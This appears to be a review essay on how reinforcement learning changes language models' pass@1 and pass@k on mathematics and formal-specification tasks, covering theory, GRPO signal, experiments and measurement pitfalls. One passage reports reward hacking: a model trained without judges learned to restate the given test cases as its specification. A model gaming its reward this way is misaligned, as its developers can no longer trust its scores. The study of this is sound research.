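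Liu's main theorem assumes exclusive specialisation, which means that each strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can. Under this assumption, every change that raises pass@1 lowers the success rate on at least one problem. This is because the strategies' shares add up to 1, so any change must reduce some strategy's share, and the problems that only this strategy can solve then become harder for the model.

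The theorem also gives an exact condition that covers strategies with overlapping abilities. Call a change a free lunch if it raises the success rate on at least one problem and lowers it on none. No free lunch exists if and only if we can assign every problem a positive price such that

Σ (price of problem x) × (success rate of strategy j on x)

comes to the same total for every strategy j. In the example, a price of 1 for each of A's three problems and 3 for B's problem gives both strategies a total of 3. When such prices exist, moving probability from one strategy to another leaves the priced sum of success rates unchanged. If one problem gains, another has to lose. The other half of the theorem, that such prices always exist when there is no free lunch, follows from a standard result about linear inequalities called Stiemke's lemma.

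### Cases in which both measures rise

A free lunch exists when one strategy is at least as good as all the others on every problem and better on some. Moving towards that strategy then doesn't hurt performance on any problem. A strategy that is close to the best on every problem can also be enough for this, as in one of Liu's examples.

| Problem | Success of strategy 1 | Success of strategy 2 | Success of strategy 3 |
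|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Second | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.96 |
| Third | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

Each strategy is the best on one problem, but training a model to use only one of them can still raise both pass@1 and pass@k. Suppose a model uses strategy 1 for 60% of its attempts and strategy 2 for the rest. Its success rates on the three problems are 0.96, 0.94 and 0.50. If training moves it entirely to strategy 3, they become 0.96, 0.96 and 1.00. RL could have this effect by teaching a model one reliable general method in place of several narrow ones.

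Even when a model must get worse at some problem, its pass@k over the whole benchmark doesn't have to fall. The four-problem example illustrates this if the model instead starts out using strategy A only 20% of the time.

| Share of A | Pass@1 | Pass@4 | Pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.35 | 0.69 | 0.98 |
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| 95% | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.89 |

Between 20% and 50%, the success rate on B's problem falls from 0.8 to 0.5, as the theorem requires, but the rates on the other three rise from 0.2 to 0.5, and pass@k improves at every k. Further training in the same direction raises pass@1 again but lowers pass@4 and pass@16. A single RL run could therefore first widen the set of problems solved and then narrow it, and comparing only the first and last checkpoints would not show the reversal.

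Whether the trained model falls behind at large k depends on whether the loss affects the hardest problems. Liu proves that, given exclusive specialisation, the trained model must fall behind at some large k if the model's hardest problems can be solved only by strategies whose average success is below the model's pass@1. The 60/40 start meets this condition because its hardest problem depends on B, whose average success of 0.25 is below the pass@1 of 0.55. The 20/80 start does not, because its hardest problems depend on A.

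In the abstract and discussion, Liu goes beyond these results, stating that removing the crossover eliminates the whole gain in pass@1 and that no setting can improve pass@1 without a crossover. The proof covers a stricter rule, under which results may not get worse on any problem. The move from 20% to 50% breaks that rule, yet it raises pass@1 by 15 points without a crossover. Liu's theorem lists this kind of case as an exception.

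The trade-off also disappears if the model can choose its strategy separately for each problem. Liu proves that when every problem has its own independent policy and training follows the exact gradient, the success rate on each problem never falls. In the four-problem example, such a model would learn to use A on three problems and B on the fourth, and would always solve all four.

### From the theorem to language models

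Real language models fall somewhere between these extremes. They adapt their approach to the question, but habits also spread from one question to another. Liu's theorem can't show where a particular model falls, because it takes the strategies and their success rates as given. It also assumes that RL only changes how often the model uses each strategy. But a model that learns to make fewer arithmetic mistakes carries out its existing strategies better, which could raise its success rate on every problem at once. The statement that RL "cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is therefore partly built into the assumptions.

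Liu's evidence from real models is one set of published scores for Qwen2.5-7B, before and after training with GRPO. On Omni-MATH, a benchmark of olympiad-level problems, the trained model's lead shrinks from 14.9 points at one attempt to 3.0 points at 64, and at 256 it trails by 0.8 points. On MATH500, it stays ahead through 256 attempts. These results fit the theory, but they would also fit others, and the 0.8-point deficit is small. Nobody identified the strategies in either model or checked whether any problem depended on only one of them.

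Nguyen, La and colleagues (2025), in *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox*, looked for interference between problems more directly. In a small training step on solution y to problem x, the log-probability of another solution y′ to problem x′ changes by approximately

η × A × (dot product of the two solutions' gradients)

where η is the step size and A is the advantage of y. Two solutions whose gradients point in similar directions rise and fall together. When they point in opposite directions, reinforcing one suppresses the other.

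Nguyen and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math and Llama-3.2 models on about 40,000 mathematics problems. During training, the probability of correct solutions that the starting model had written declined, and each update had a growing effect on problems outside its own batch. Pass@1 rose throughout, but pass@256, averaged over four test sets, fell below the starting model's after about 300 steps. Between pairs of checkpoints, stronger interference between problems went with a larger drop in pass@128. They report that the KL penalty and PPO-style clipping did not prevent this, as one would expect if the shift towards shared strategies is part of the optimum itself.

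The decline may only mean that the model now gives more probability to other correct solutions, as with the test loss in supervised fine-tuning. The link to pass@128 makes a real loss of ability more likely, but both quantities also change with the amount of training, which could explain the link.

*The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) compares DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model with ProRL, a version that Nvidia trained further with RL. It groups questions by which model solved them and reports each model's perplexity on solutions written by Claude Sonnet 4. Perplexity is higher when a model gives a text less probability. On 2024 AIME questions that only the starting model solved, perplexity rose from 1.70 to 2.12 after RL. On olympiad questions that only the RL model solved, it fell from 1.65 to 1.38. RL therefore seems to have made suitable reasoning less probable on the questions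 the model stopped solving and more probable on those it began to solve. But perplexity also rose on AIME questions that neither model solved, from 8.76 to 14.91, so part of the increase on the questions it stopped solving may simply reflect a move away from Claude's way of writing.

### Problems that give no learning signal

GRPO, as noted earlier, compares each answer's reward with the average of its group. The answer's advantage is

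A = (r − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it has an advantage of 2.65 and each wrong answer has −0.38. If four are correct, each correct answer has an advantage of 1 and each wrong one has −1. If all eight are correct or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and only the KL term, if there is one, changes the model, as *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes.

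*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update from a group with c correct answers out of G is a push from the average wrong answer towards the average correct one, multiplied by

√(c(G − c)) / G

This is the standard deviation of the rewards. For a group of eight, it is 0.33 with one correct answer, 0.5 with four, and 0 with none or eight. On average across the groups a model is likely to draw, a problem with p of 0.5 gives about 18 times as much signal as one with p of 0.01, and about 180 times as much as one with p of 0.001.

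More groups can become uninformative as the model improves. *PAPO* (2026) reports that in a run with Qwen2.5-7B, the share of samples with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as accuracy levelled off. Groups with only correct answers do little harm, since the model has mostly mastered those problems. GRPO is better than supervised fine-tuning in this respect, because it largely stops training on problems the model almost always solves, while cross-entropy keeps raising the model's confidence in the reference solution. Groups with only wrong answers are a bigger obstacle to widening the set of problems solved, and if the model always gives the same wrong answer to a problem, every group for that problem will be of this kind.

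Measuring rewards against a fixed reference point would avoid zero advantages. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proposes giving every correct answer an advantage of 1 and every wrong answer an advantage of −1, regardless of the other answers in its group. When every answer in a group is wrong, training then pushes the model away from all of them, but the group still contains no correct answer to move towards.

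Which problems RL can directly improve depends on how many answers the model samples per problem over the whole run. If training visits each problem ten times and samples eight answers each time, it draws 80 answers per problem. If the model's chance p of solving a problem stays at 0.005, it has a 33% chance of producing at least one correct answer, which is the starting model's pass@80 on that problem. At p = 0.0001, the chance is below 1%. RL can therefore make rare correct answers frequent, but the starting model has to produce the first one.

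Training on easier problems can still affect problems beyond this reach, because they share parameters. It may teach the model something that helps it solve a harder problem, or it may interfere. *POPE* (2026) tested this by training on a hard problem with and without an easy one. Adding an unrelated easy problem substantially slowed learning on the hard one, because training mostly improved the easy one first. Problems with p near 1/k determine pass@k at large k. They give little signal of their own, so changes in their success rates depend largely on what the model learns from other problems.

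## Results of reinforcement learning in later models

In theory, RL can raise or lower pass@k, so its effect on real models has to be measured. The result also depends on which model the RL model is compared with. In the earlier example, the base model solves 50% of problems within 100 attempts, the best SFT checkpoint solves 70%, and a later, over-trained checkpoint solves 60%. If RL then raises the over-trained checkpoint to 65%, the RL model is five points better than the checkpoint it started from, five points worse than the best SFT checkpoint, and 15 points better than the base model. A paper could report any of these differences as the effect of RL on pass@100.

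Havrilla and colleagues reported results for two SFT checkpoints, and PPO on their 7B model achieved a higher pass@96 than either. Later studies rarely report enough results to make more than one of the three comparisons.

### Reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning

Dang and colleagues ran the experiment closest to Havrilla's, training several SFT checkpoints of Qwen-2.5-0.5B with PPO on GSM8K. Pass@1 kept improving, but pass@k at larger k sometimes fell. PPO therefore did not reliably restore the pass@k that SFT had lost, and it could lower it further. Both experiments used PPO on GSM8K, but Havrilla's smaller model has 14 times as many parameters as Dang's. Havrilla and colleagues also used a KL penalty and LoRA to keep their model near its starting point, and they kept the checkpoint that did best on validation problems. Neither group tested which of these differences determines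 how pass@k changes.

Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, compared SFT and RL more directly by starting both from the same pretrained checkpoints. They pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and saved checkpoints along the way. They then trained these checkpoints on grade-school problems from OpenMathInstruct, which has about 23 correct solutions per problem. SFT used one randomly chosen solution for each problem. RL used GRPO with 32 samples per problem and had access only to the final answers.

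SFT raised pass@1 and pass@32 on GSM8K. RL on top of SFT raised pass@1 further but slightly lowered pass@32. Applying RL directly to the pretrained checkpoint, without SFT, raised both scores. The researchers concluded that RL by itself widens the range of problems a model can solve, and that the narrowing seen in other studies comes largely from the SFT stage.

Their other results support a weaker conclusion. After at least 10 billion tokens of pretraining, SFT alone, SFT followed by RL, and direct RL all reached about the same pass@8 and pass@32. Direct RL looks better than RL after SFT because it is compared with a pretrained model that solves few problems, whereas RL after SFT is compared with a model in which SFT has already produced most of the available gain.

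The researchers also fine-tuned on all of the roughly 23 solutions per problem. This stronger SFT model had better pass@8 and pass@32 than either direct RL or SFT followed by RL. Adding RL to it gave the best pass@1 but lowered pass@8 and pass@32, so the trade-off between pass@1 and pass@k returned.

*AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger gain from RL over an SFT model, on a different kind of task. The models were trained to turn a programming problem written in English into a formal specification for the proof assistant Lean, stating which inputs are valid and which outputs are correct. An attempt counts as correct if the file compiles, the specification passes a set of test cases, and language models acting as judges approve it. *AUXSPEC* fine-tuned Qwen3.8-27B, an Alibaba model, on 19,492 examples, then trained it with RL on 8,579 problems that were not in the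 SFT data.

On 300 test problems, RL raised pass@1 from 18.7% to 65.7% and pass@256 from 85.7% to 96.3%. The RL model scored higher at every k, and it solved more problems with eight attempts (88.2%) than the SFT model did with 256. Within 256 attempts, the RL model solved 33 problems that the SFT model missed, and missed one that the SFT model solved, a difference that would almost never arise by chance.

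The gap was still closing, from 13.0 points at 128 attempts to 10.6 at 256, partly because the RL model had few problems left to solve. But each doubling helped the SFT model less than the one before (5.8 points on reaching 64 attempts, then 4.3, then 2.7). If every further doubling added two thirds as much as the previous one, the SFT model would level off at about 91%. This rough extrapolation suggests that the SFT model is unlikely to overtake the RL model at any practical k.

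Most of the improvement from RL seems to be real. The reward relied on the same kinds of checks as the test, so the model might have learned to satisfy the judges without writing better specifications. But RL also raised pass@4 from 77.2% to 90.5% on Verina, a separate benchmark that scores specifications against reference versions written by people. An expert review confirmed 90 of 100 accepted outputs. With 256 attempts per problem, occasional false acceptances add up, so pass@256 is probably a little too high for both models.

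Much of the improvement may come from learning to write Lean that compiles. In an earlier version of the SFT model, 73% of attempts failed to compile and 20% were correct, so about three quarters of the attempts that compiled were correct. During RL, compilation failures fell from 49% of attempts in the first 40 steps to 15.5% in the last 40. Because every problem requires code that compiles, improving this skill can raise pass@k even on the hardest problems. For example, if only 2% of a model's compiling attempts at a problem are correct, increasing the share of attempts that compile from 27% to 80% raises the chance that an attempt is correct from 0.54% to 1.6%, and pass@256 from 75% to 98%.

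RL may also have restored abilities that SFT had suppressed. The original Qwen model solved 84.1% of the 2025 AIME problems in a single attempt, the SFT model 31.0%, and the RL model 69.3%, even though its RL training used only programming tasks. Bansal and colleagues found a smaller drop after SFT, which lowered their model's average score on six tests outside mathematics by 4 to 8 points, while direct RL barely lowered it. These are single-attempt scores, but they suggest that an SFT model can be a low baseline even when its results on the training task don't show it.

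The pass@256 comparison in *AUXSPEC* includes only the finished SFT model. An earlier SFT checkpoint might have scored higher at 256 attempts, as the two-epoch model did in Havrilla's experiment. The 10.6-point difference in *AUXSPEC* leaves more room for such an improvement than the five-point difference in Havrilla's experiment.

### Reinforcement learning from pretrained and distilled models

The best-known evidence that RL narrows the set of problems a model can solve uses the pretrained model as its baseline. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared pretrained Qwen2.5 and Llama-3.1 models with versions that other researchers had trained with GRPO on GSM8K and MATH. On six mathematics benchmarks, the RL models did better with one attempt, but the pretrained models overtook them as k grew into the tens or hundreds.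 On Minerva, a set of quantitative science questions, the pretrained 32B model led by about 9 points at k = 128.

Yue and colleagues also found the crossover in two publicly released RL models, Oat-Zero-7B and DAPO-32B, which are known for good results on AIME. With few attempts, RL training raised scores almost 30 points above the pretrained model's, but with many attempts the pretrained model scored higher. The pattern held in programming and in questions about images, where RL had started from models that were already instruction-tuned or distilled.

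Lucky guesses could favour the pretrained model, because its samples vary more. To check this, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K questions each model had solved, those with average accuracy below 5%. The pretrained model had valid reasoning for 24 of 25 questions and the RL model for 23 of 25. On AIME 2024, the figures were five of six and four of six. Lucky guesses therefore explain little of the pretrained model's success on these two tests, but the check covered few questions and did not include Minerva, where the pretrained model's lead was large.

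Yue and colleagues go further and conclude that the RL models' reasoning already exists in the pretrained models, whose ability limits what RL can achieve. But whether a model already has some piece of reasoning is a matter of degree. If a pretrained model would need a million attempts to find a solution, its ability to find it is of no practical use. The *AUXSPEC* result shows that RL can take a model well past its starting point at the sample counts people actually use.

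In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary GRPO on a wider range of starting models. They trained five models of 7 or 8 billion parameters and tested each on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and MATH500. Averaged over all 15 combinations of model and benchmark, pass@256 fell by only 0.5 points, but there were large changes in both directions. Pass@256 rose in seven combinations, fell in six and stayed the same in two.

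The AIME results are noisy because one problem is worth 3.3 points. On MATH500, three of the five changes exceed two standard errors, calculated as in Miller's paper. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's score fell 18.2 points, from 73.6% to 55.4%. Qwen3-8B's score rose 4.7 points, and that of DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, a distilled reasoning model, rose 6.0.

The two gains come from models with suspiciously low starting scores. Before RL, the distilled 8B model solved 10% of the 2025 AIME problems within 256 attempts, while DeepSeek's older and much smaller 1.5B distilled model solved 70% in tests by Kim and colleagues. Something in the test settings, perhaps a limit on answer length, must have held the 8B model back. RL may have raised pass@256 by teaching the models to finish their answers within the limit, which is useful but is weak evidence that they can solve harder mathematics. The loss on Llama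 is harder to dismiss, since its pass@1 rose from 9.2% to 12.4% while its pass@256 fell sharply.

At much larger scale, Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Ring-Zero*, applied RL directly to a trillion-parameter pretrained model from the Chinese company Ant Group. Early in training, pass@1024 rose and then levelled off, while pass@1 continued to climb. By 3,600 steps, the model solved 89.1% of the 2024 AIME problems with a single attempt.

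Tang and colleagues describe this as a phase of discovery followed by a phase of sharpening. The rise is good evidence that RL can increase pass@k at a very large k, because guessing or a few extra samples would have helped the pretrained model too. The levelling off is harder to interpret, because a model close to 100% can barely improve, and on a test like AIME, random guessing alone would solve 64% of problems within 1,024 attempts.

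Tang and colleagues believe that RL activates abilities that pretraining left dormant, and that it cannot invent mathematics absent from the pretraining data. Yue and colleagues also see pretraining as the source of what RL brings out, so the two groups disagree less than the word "discovery" suggests. They differ over whether RL makes more problems solvable at a given number of attempts, and the answer can vary by model.

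### Adding teacher solutions to reinforcement learning

Cai and colleagues also tried to push pass@256 up deliberately. Their method targets problems for which every sampled answer is wrong, so that GRPO has nothing to learn from. It works in rounds:

1. The model makes up to 256 attempts at each training problem, and the researchers sort the problems by how many attempts the first correct answer took.
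2. They pick ten problems that the model solved only after more than 32 attempts and ten that it did not solve at all. A teacher model writes solutions to these 20 problems, and the student trains on them by SFT.
3. GRPO then trains the student on problems from a chosen range of difficulty.

After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points higher than in the starting models. For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH500, it rose from 73.6% to 88.0%, whereas it fell by 18 points under ordinary GRPO.

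These gains do not show that RL alone can raise both pass@1 and pass@k, because the method adds SFT on a teacher's solutions. The teacher supplies solutions to only 20 problems per round, but these are problems for which the student could not sample a correct solution. The method differs from ordinary GRPO in its choice of problems and number of training rounds as well, so comparing the two cannot separate the teacher's effect from the curriculum's. The curriculum also ended below ordinary GRPO for Qwen3-8B on MATH500, on both pass@1 (34.4% against 46.2%) and pass@256 (94.8% against 96.4%).

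The paper's percentages imply that Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct left 53 of the 560 test problems unsolved before training, while its count of individual problems gives 86. The change is in the same direction in both, but the exact number of newly solved problems is uncertain.

### The comparisons side by side

The table groups the results by baseline model. All scores are percentages. One-attempt scores are pass@1, except those from Havrilla and colleagues, which are greedy accuracy.

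| RL run and test | Baseline | One attempt | Many attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Havrilla and colleagues, PPO, Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | SFT, four epochs | 41 → 44 | k = 96: 72 → 77 |
| Havrilla and colleagues, PPO, Llama-2 7B, GSM8K | SFT, two epochs | 36 → 43 | k = 96: 76 → 80 |
| Dang and colleagues, PPO, Qwen-2.5-0.5B, GSM8K | Several SFT checkpoints | Rises | Larger k: can fall |
| Bansal and colleagues, GRPO, 1B model, GSM8K | SFT, one solution per problem | Rises | k = 32: falls slightly |
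| Wang and colleagues, Qwen3.8-27B, Lean specifications | Finished SFT model | 18.7 → 65.7 | k = 256: 85.7 → 96.3 |
| Bansal and colleagues, GRPO, 1B model, GSM8K | Pretrained on 4 billion tokens | About 2 → 18 | k = 32: rises |
| Yue and colleagues, GRPO, Qwen2.5-32B, Minerva | Pretrained | Rises | k = 128: about 9 points lower |
| Tang and colleagues, trillion-parameter model, mathematics | Pretrained | Rises throughout | k = 1,024: rises, then levels off |
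| Cai and colleagues, GRPO, Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Pretrained | 17.7 → 24.0 | k = 256: 94.1 → 92.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, GRPO, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | Instruction-tuned | 9.2 → 12.4 | k = 256: 73.6 → 55.4 |
| Cai and colleagues, GRPO, DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B, MATH500 | Distilled | 15.2 → 13.4 | k = 256: 78.2 → 84.2 |
| Cai and colleagues, curriculum with teacher solutions, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, MATH500 | Instruction-tuned | 9.2 → 15.4 | k = 256: 73.6 → 88.0 |

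Reinforcement learning has produced both gains and losses in pass@k, whether the baseline is an SFT model or a pretrained one, so the type of baseline does not determine the direction of the change. The result also depends on k. Bansal and colleagues measured pass@k only up to k = 32, while the pretrained models in Yue's study often needed more attempts than that to overtake the RL models. A direct-RL model could therefore be ahead at 32 attempts, as Bansal and colleagues found, and behind at 256.

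### Earlier training on the same problems

Bansal and colleagues hypothesize that RL fails to raise pass@32 after SFT because the model has already seen solutions to the same problems. RL would then refine those solutions and do little to push the model toward others. Testing this hypothesis would require comparing a model trained with SFT and RL on different problems with one trained on the same problems in both stages.

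Results from other groups are mixed. *AUXSPEC* used different problems for SFT and RL, and pass@256 rose, as the hypothesis predicts. Havrilla and colleagues used the same GSM8K problems for SFT and PPO, and the 7B model's pass@96 still rose. The models that lost pass@k in Yue's mathematics experiments had gone straight from pretraining to RL, so a loss can occur without a separate SFT stage.

Another experiment by Bansal and colleagues counts against a simple version of the hypothesis. At each training step, they computed an SFT update and an RL update from the same parameters and applied their average. This gave the highest pass@32 of any method that used one solution per problem, at every pretraining checkpoint they tested. Training on the reference solutions therefore does not in itself prevent a high pass@32. However, pass@1 was lower than with either direct RL or SFT.

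### Room for improvement

A model has little room to improve its pass@k if it already solves nearly every problem within k attempts, as Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did on MATH500 in the study by Kim and colleagues. The large gain in *AUXSPEC* came from a model with a pass@1 below 20%. Wang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which prolonged RL widened the set of solvable problems most when the starting model was weak.

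A model needs some ability for RL to build on, as well as room to improve. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct left more than a quarter of MATH500 unsolved at 256 attempts, but ordinary GRPO made it much worse. Bansal and colleagues ran the same RL recipe from different points in pretraining and found that checkpoints with a higher pass@k before RL generally had a higher pass@k after it.

RL also gave inconsistent results on the earliest checkpoints. Two runs that started from the checkpoint at 4 billion pretraining tokens, and differed only in their random seed, had almost identical rewards on the training problems. On GSM8K, however, one substantially improved both pass@1 and pass@32, while the other barely improved pass@1 and lowered pass@32. This difference disappeared by 10 billion tokens. For the unstable checkpoints, Bansal and colleagues report the runs that worked, so the rise in pass@1 from 2%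 to 18% is a result RL can achieve there rather than its usual result.

A model with greater starting ability has less room for improvement. RL can improve pass@k at large k most when the model solves many problems occasionally but few of them reliably. The available results are consistent with this, but no study has varied starting ability and room for improvement separately.

### Training length

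Tracking pass@k through a single run tests the effect of training length better than comparing finished models does. In Yue's study, pass@256 fell as RL continued, while pass@1 improved. Pass@256 also fell in the run by Nguyen and colleagues, but in *Ring-Zero*, pass@1024 rose and then held steady.

The *Ring-Zero* curve does not show the effect of training length alone, because other settings also changed during training. The maximum answer length doubled every 800 steps, from about 4,000 tokens to 64,000, and the researchers moved to harder problems partway through. Longer answers could explain some of the early rise. The KL penalty also differed from the standard one, because the researchers replaced its reference model with the latest checkpoint every 400 steps. The penalty therefore limited how fast the model changed but did not keep it close to the pretrained model.

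Cai and colleagues cite ProRL, the Nvidia project behind the 1.5B model discussed earlier, as evidence that longer, carefully controlled RL can widen the range of problems a model can solve. This is consistent with the drops in pass@k in other runs if the effect of further training depends on the settings. The evidence rules out a rule that more RL always lowers pass@k or always raises it.

A flawed reward can also make scores fall after they have risen. Wang and colleagues trained a 9B version of their model without the language-model judges, so passing the test cases was enough to earn full reward. Pass@4 rose from 24.3% to 62.0% over 100 steps, then dropped to 35.7% by step 150, and pass@1 also rose and then fell. The model had learned to restate the given test cases as its specification, which satisfied the reward but failed the evaluation. A drop in both scores suggests a flawed reward,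 because lost diversity would lower pass@k while pass@1 rose.

### Problem difficulty and the number of samples

Direct RL was less effective on harder problems. When Bansal and colleagues moved from grade-school problems to MATH, direct RL still improved on the pretrained model but scored lower than SFT followed by RL at every stage of pretraining. Adding 10 billion tokens of mathematical text to pretraining made the gains from RL much larger and narrowed the gap between the two methods. Increasing the model from 1 billion to 4 billion parameters raised its scores before and after RL but did not increase the gain from RL.

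This is one of the few factors that an experiment has isolated, and the result suggests that direct RL on hard problems needs a model that already has the relevant knowledge. Because the added text included solutions to MATH-style problems, the model in effect did some of its supervised learning during pretraining, which makes the comparison between "RL alone" and "SFT followed by RL" less clear.

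Bansal and colleagues tested groups of 5 and 64 samples per problem on easy and hard subsets of the grade-school problems. A larger group is more likely to contain a correct answer, and the model learned more from each problem it visited when groups were larger. But both group sizes ended with similar pass@1 and pass@8, and groups of 5 did better for a fixed amount of computation, especially on the hard subset.

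The hard subset consisted of problems that a similar model solved at most 8 times in 64 attempts. For problems at the upper end of that range, about half of all groups of 5 samples contain a correct answer, so small groups were enough to learn from them. The experiment provides less evidence about the problems that determine pass@k at large k, such as those with a success rate of one in a thousand, for which even a group of 64 would usually contain no correct answer.

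### The task and its reward

RL can learn more from failed attempts at formal specification than from failed attempts at ordinary mathematics. The *AUXSPEC* reward gives partial credit based on the first check an attempt fails, such as 0.1 for failing to compile, 0.2 for failing the tests and 0.4 for failing the judges' final review. In the 27B model's run, 37% of the groups for specification tasks contained no fully correct attempt. Rewards still differed within 88% of these groups, so the model could learn which attempts had come closer.

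The training also included repair tasks, which made up 40% of each batch. The model received one of its own failed attempts, together with compiler messages or the judges' comments, and had to correct it. This feedback gave the model information about its errors that a final-answer reward does not contain.

Partial credit and repair tasks could both explain why RL raised pass@256 here and often lowered it in mathematics, but the evidence is incomplete. When Wang and colleagues removed the repair tasks from the 9B model's training, pass@4 reached 67.3% after about 6,300 problems, compared with 71.7% for the full method after about 6,200. Repair seems to raise pass@4 a little. None of their ablations replaced partial credit with a plain reward of 0 or 1, and none measured pass@256.

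The choice of RL algorithm seems to matter less. Yue and colleagues compared six algorithms, including PPO and GRPO, by measuring how far each trained model's pass@1 fell below the pretrained model's pass@256. The gap was large for all six and varied little between them. This comparison shows how much of the pretrained model's range RL turns into reliable answers, but not whether the algorithms differ in how much pass@256 they preserve.

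Training a model on its own samples without a correctness reward can also narrow its answers. Wang and colleagues had their 9B model write specifications and trained it to match the token probabilities that the 27B SFT model assigned to them. On the easier Verina problems, pass@1 rose from 39.8% to 44.7%, while pass@4 fell from 75.9% to 63.0%. On the *AUXSPEC* test problems, pass@4 fell from 24.3% to 5.3%, largely because the model had converged on one way of writing specifications, which often failed to compile. Training the same 9B model with the correctness-based reward instead raised pass@4 on those problems to 82.7%.

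## Measurement errors that create or hide a loss in pass@k

Many reported changes in pass@k are only a few points, and they appear at large k, where a handful of problems determines the score. Changes this small can depend on the choice of test problems, the length limit on answers or the sampling temperature. Yang (2026), in *When pass@k Crossovers Are Real—and Why*, retested nine public RL models and found that chance could explain most of the crossovers in their pass@k curves.

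### Testing for a crossover

A typical study plots pass@k for both models, sometimes with an error bar at each k, and looks for the point where the curves cross. Separate error bars can't establish a crossover, because the RL model must be ahead at one k and behind at another, and each error bar covers only one k. Testing 128 values of k for a significant loss also makes it more likely that one will appear by chance.

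The usual correction for multiple tests, Bonferroni, divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests. This is too strict for pass@k because neighboring values, such as pass@50 and pass@51, come from the same samples and are nearly equal. In simulations based on one pair of models, the Bonferroni-corrected test detected a real loss 11% of the time, while Yang's method detected it 22% of the time.

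Yang's method works on the difference between the two curves:

1. For each problem and each k, estimate pass@k for both models with the standard estimator and subtract the starting model's value from the RL model's.
2. Average these differences over the problems to get a curve D(k), and use their spread to compute its standard error at each k.
3. Draw a random weight for each problem from a normal distribution and use the same weight at every k. The weighted sum of the problems' deviations from the average imitates the random error in the whole curve. Record its largest size, in standard errors, at any k.
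4. Repeat this 4,000 times and find the value c that 95% of the recorded maxima stay below.
5. Draw a band of c standard errors on either side of D(k).

The band contains the whole true curve about 95% of the time. In one comparison, c was 2.55, compared with 1.96 for a test at a single k. A crossover is statistically significant under this method if the band lies entirely above zero at some k and entirely below zero at a larger k.

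Yang sampled the nine models on 1,000 problems, with limits of 3,000 to 16,000 tokens per answer. For six models, the estimated curve fell below the starting model's at some k. Only one, a Qwen2.5-7B model from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, met the criterion. Its band fell below zero by less than 0.1 points, starting at k = 114, and it no longer met the criterion after a correction for testing several models. Yue and colleagues had used this model and three others from the same project as evidence that RL narrows what a model can solve.

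The test can miss a real loss. ProRL trailed its starting model by 0.9 points at 256 attempts, and Yang estimates that a test on 1,000 problems would certify a crossover that small only 14% of the time. Raising that chance to 80% would take about 8,000 problems.

### The limit on answer length

Evaluation software cuts off an answer at a maximum number of tokens, and an answer without a final result counts as wrong. RL often makes answers shorter, so the limit can penalise the starting model more. Yang measured this on the same problems at different token limits, using DeepScaleR-1.5B, which other researchers trained with RL from DeepSeek's 1.5B distilled model.

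| Token limit | Cut off, starting model | Cut off, RL model | RL lead at one attempt | RL lead at the largest k | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8,000 | 30.6% | 12.2% | +19.1 points | +0.5 (k = 64) | No crossover |
| 16,000 | 15.5% | 1.9% | +8.3 points | −1.1 (k = 256) | Curves cross at 27, not certified |
| 32,000 | 5.6% | 0.4% | +7.6 points | −1.5 (k = 64) | Curves cross at 15, certified |

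RL seems to have improved pass@k at every k when responses are limited to 8,000 tokens, but the same model has a certified loss at 32,000. The longer limit also removes more than half of the RL model's 19-point lead in pass@1, because the starting model can then finish its responses.

A tight token limit can also create a loss in pass@k. On programming problems, neither DeepScaleR nor ProRL had a certified loss with a limit of 8,000 tokens. A limit of 2,000 cut off 61% to 82% of the RL models' answers and 50% of the starting model's, and both RL models scored lower than the starting model at every k up to 64.

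A higher token limit doesn't help when a model doesn't stop writing. Pretrained Qwen2.5-1.5B failed to finish 78% of its answers with a limit of 8,000 tokens and 77% with a limit of 32,000. Two models trained from it with RL had much higher pass@k than it did at every k up to 128, but part of what they had learned was to finish their answers.

### Certified crossovers on new problems

For a cleaner test, Yang collected 1,060 competition problems that are not in DeepScaleR's training data, allowed about 32,000 tokens per answer and drew 128 samples per problem. The two 1.5B models started from the same DeepSeek-distilled model, and the two 7B models started from a different one, also distilled by DeepSeek.

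| RL model | RL lead, pass@1 | RL lead, pass@128 | Certified crossover |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | +7.6 points | −2.0 points | Yes, first loss between k = 11 and 61 |
| ProRL-1.5B | +11.4 points | −2.1 points | Yes, first loss between k = 12 and 63 |
| AceReason-Nemotron-7B | +5.3 points | +0.8 points | No |
| Skywork-OR1-7B | +3.7 points | −0.1 points | No |

The limit still cut off 7.8% of the 1.5B starting model's answers and less than 1% of the RL models'. Letting the starting model finish those answers could only raise its score, so truncation can't explain the losses at large k. The 7B results don't show that larger models avoid a crossover, because the four RL models also differ in their training recipes.

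### Problems locked onto a wrong answer

With 128 samples per problem, pass@128 measures how many problems a model solved at least once. DeepScaleR failed every attempt on 33 problems that its starting model had solved and solved 12 that the starting model had not, a net loss of 21 out of 1,060 problems. ProRL lost 33 and gained 11. The lost problems, which Yang calls "locked", made up 2% to 3% of the test problems in the comparisons where the pass@k curves crossed.

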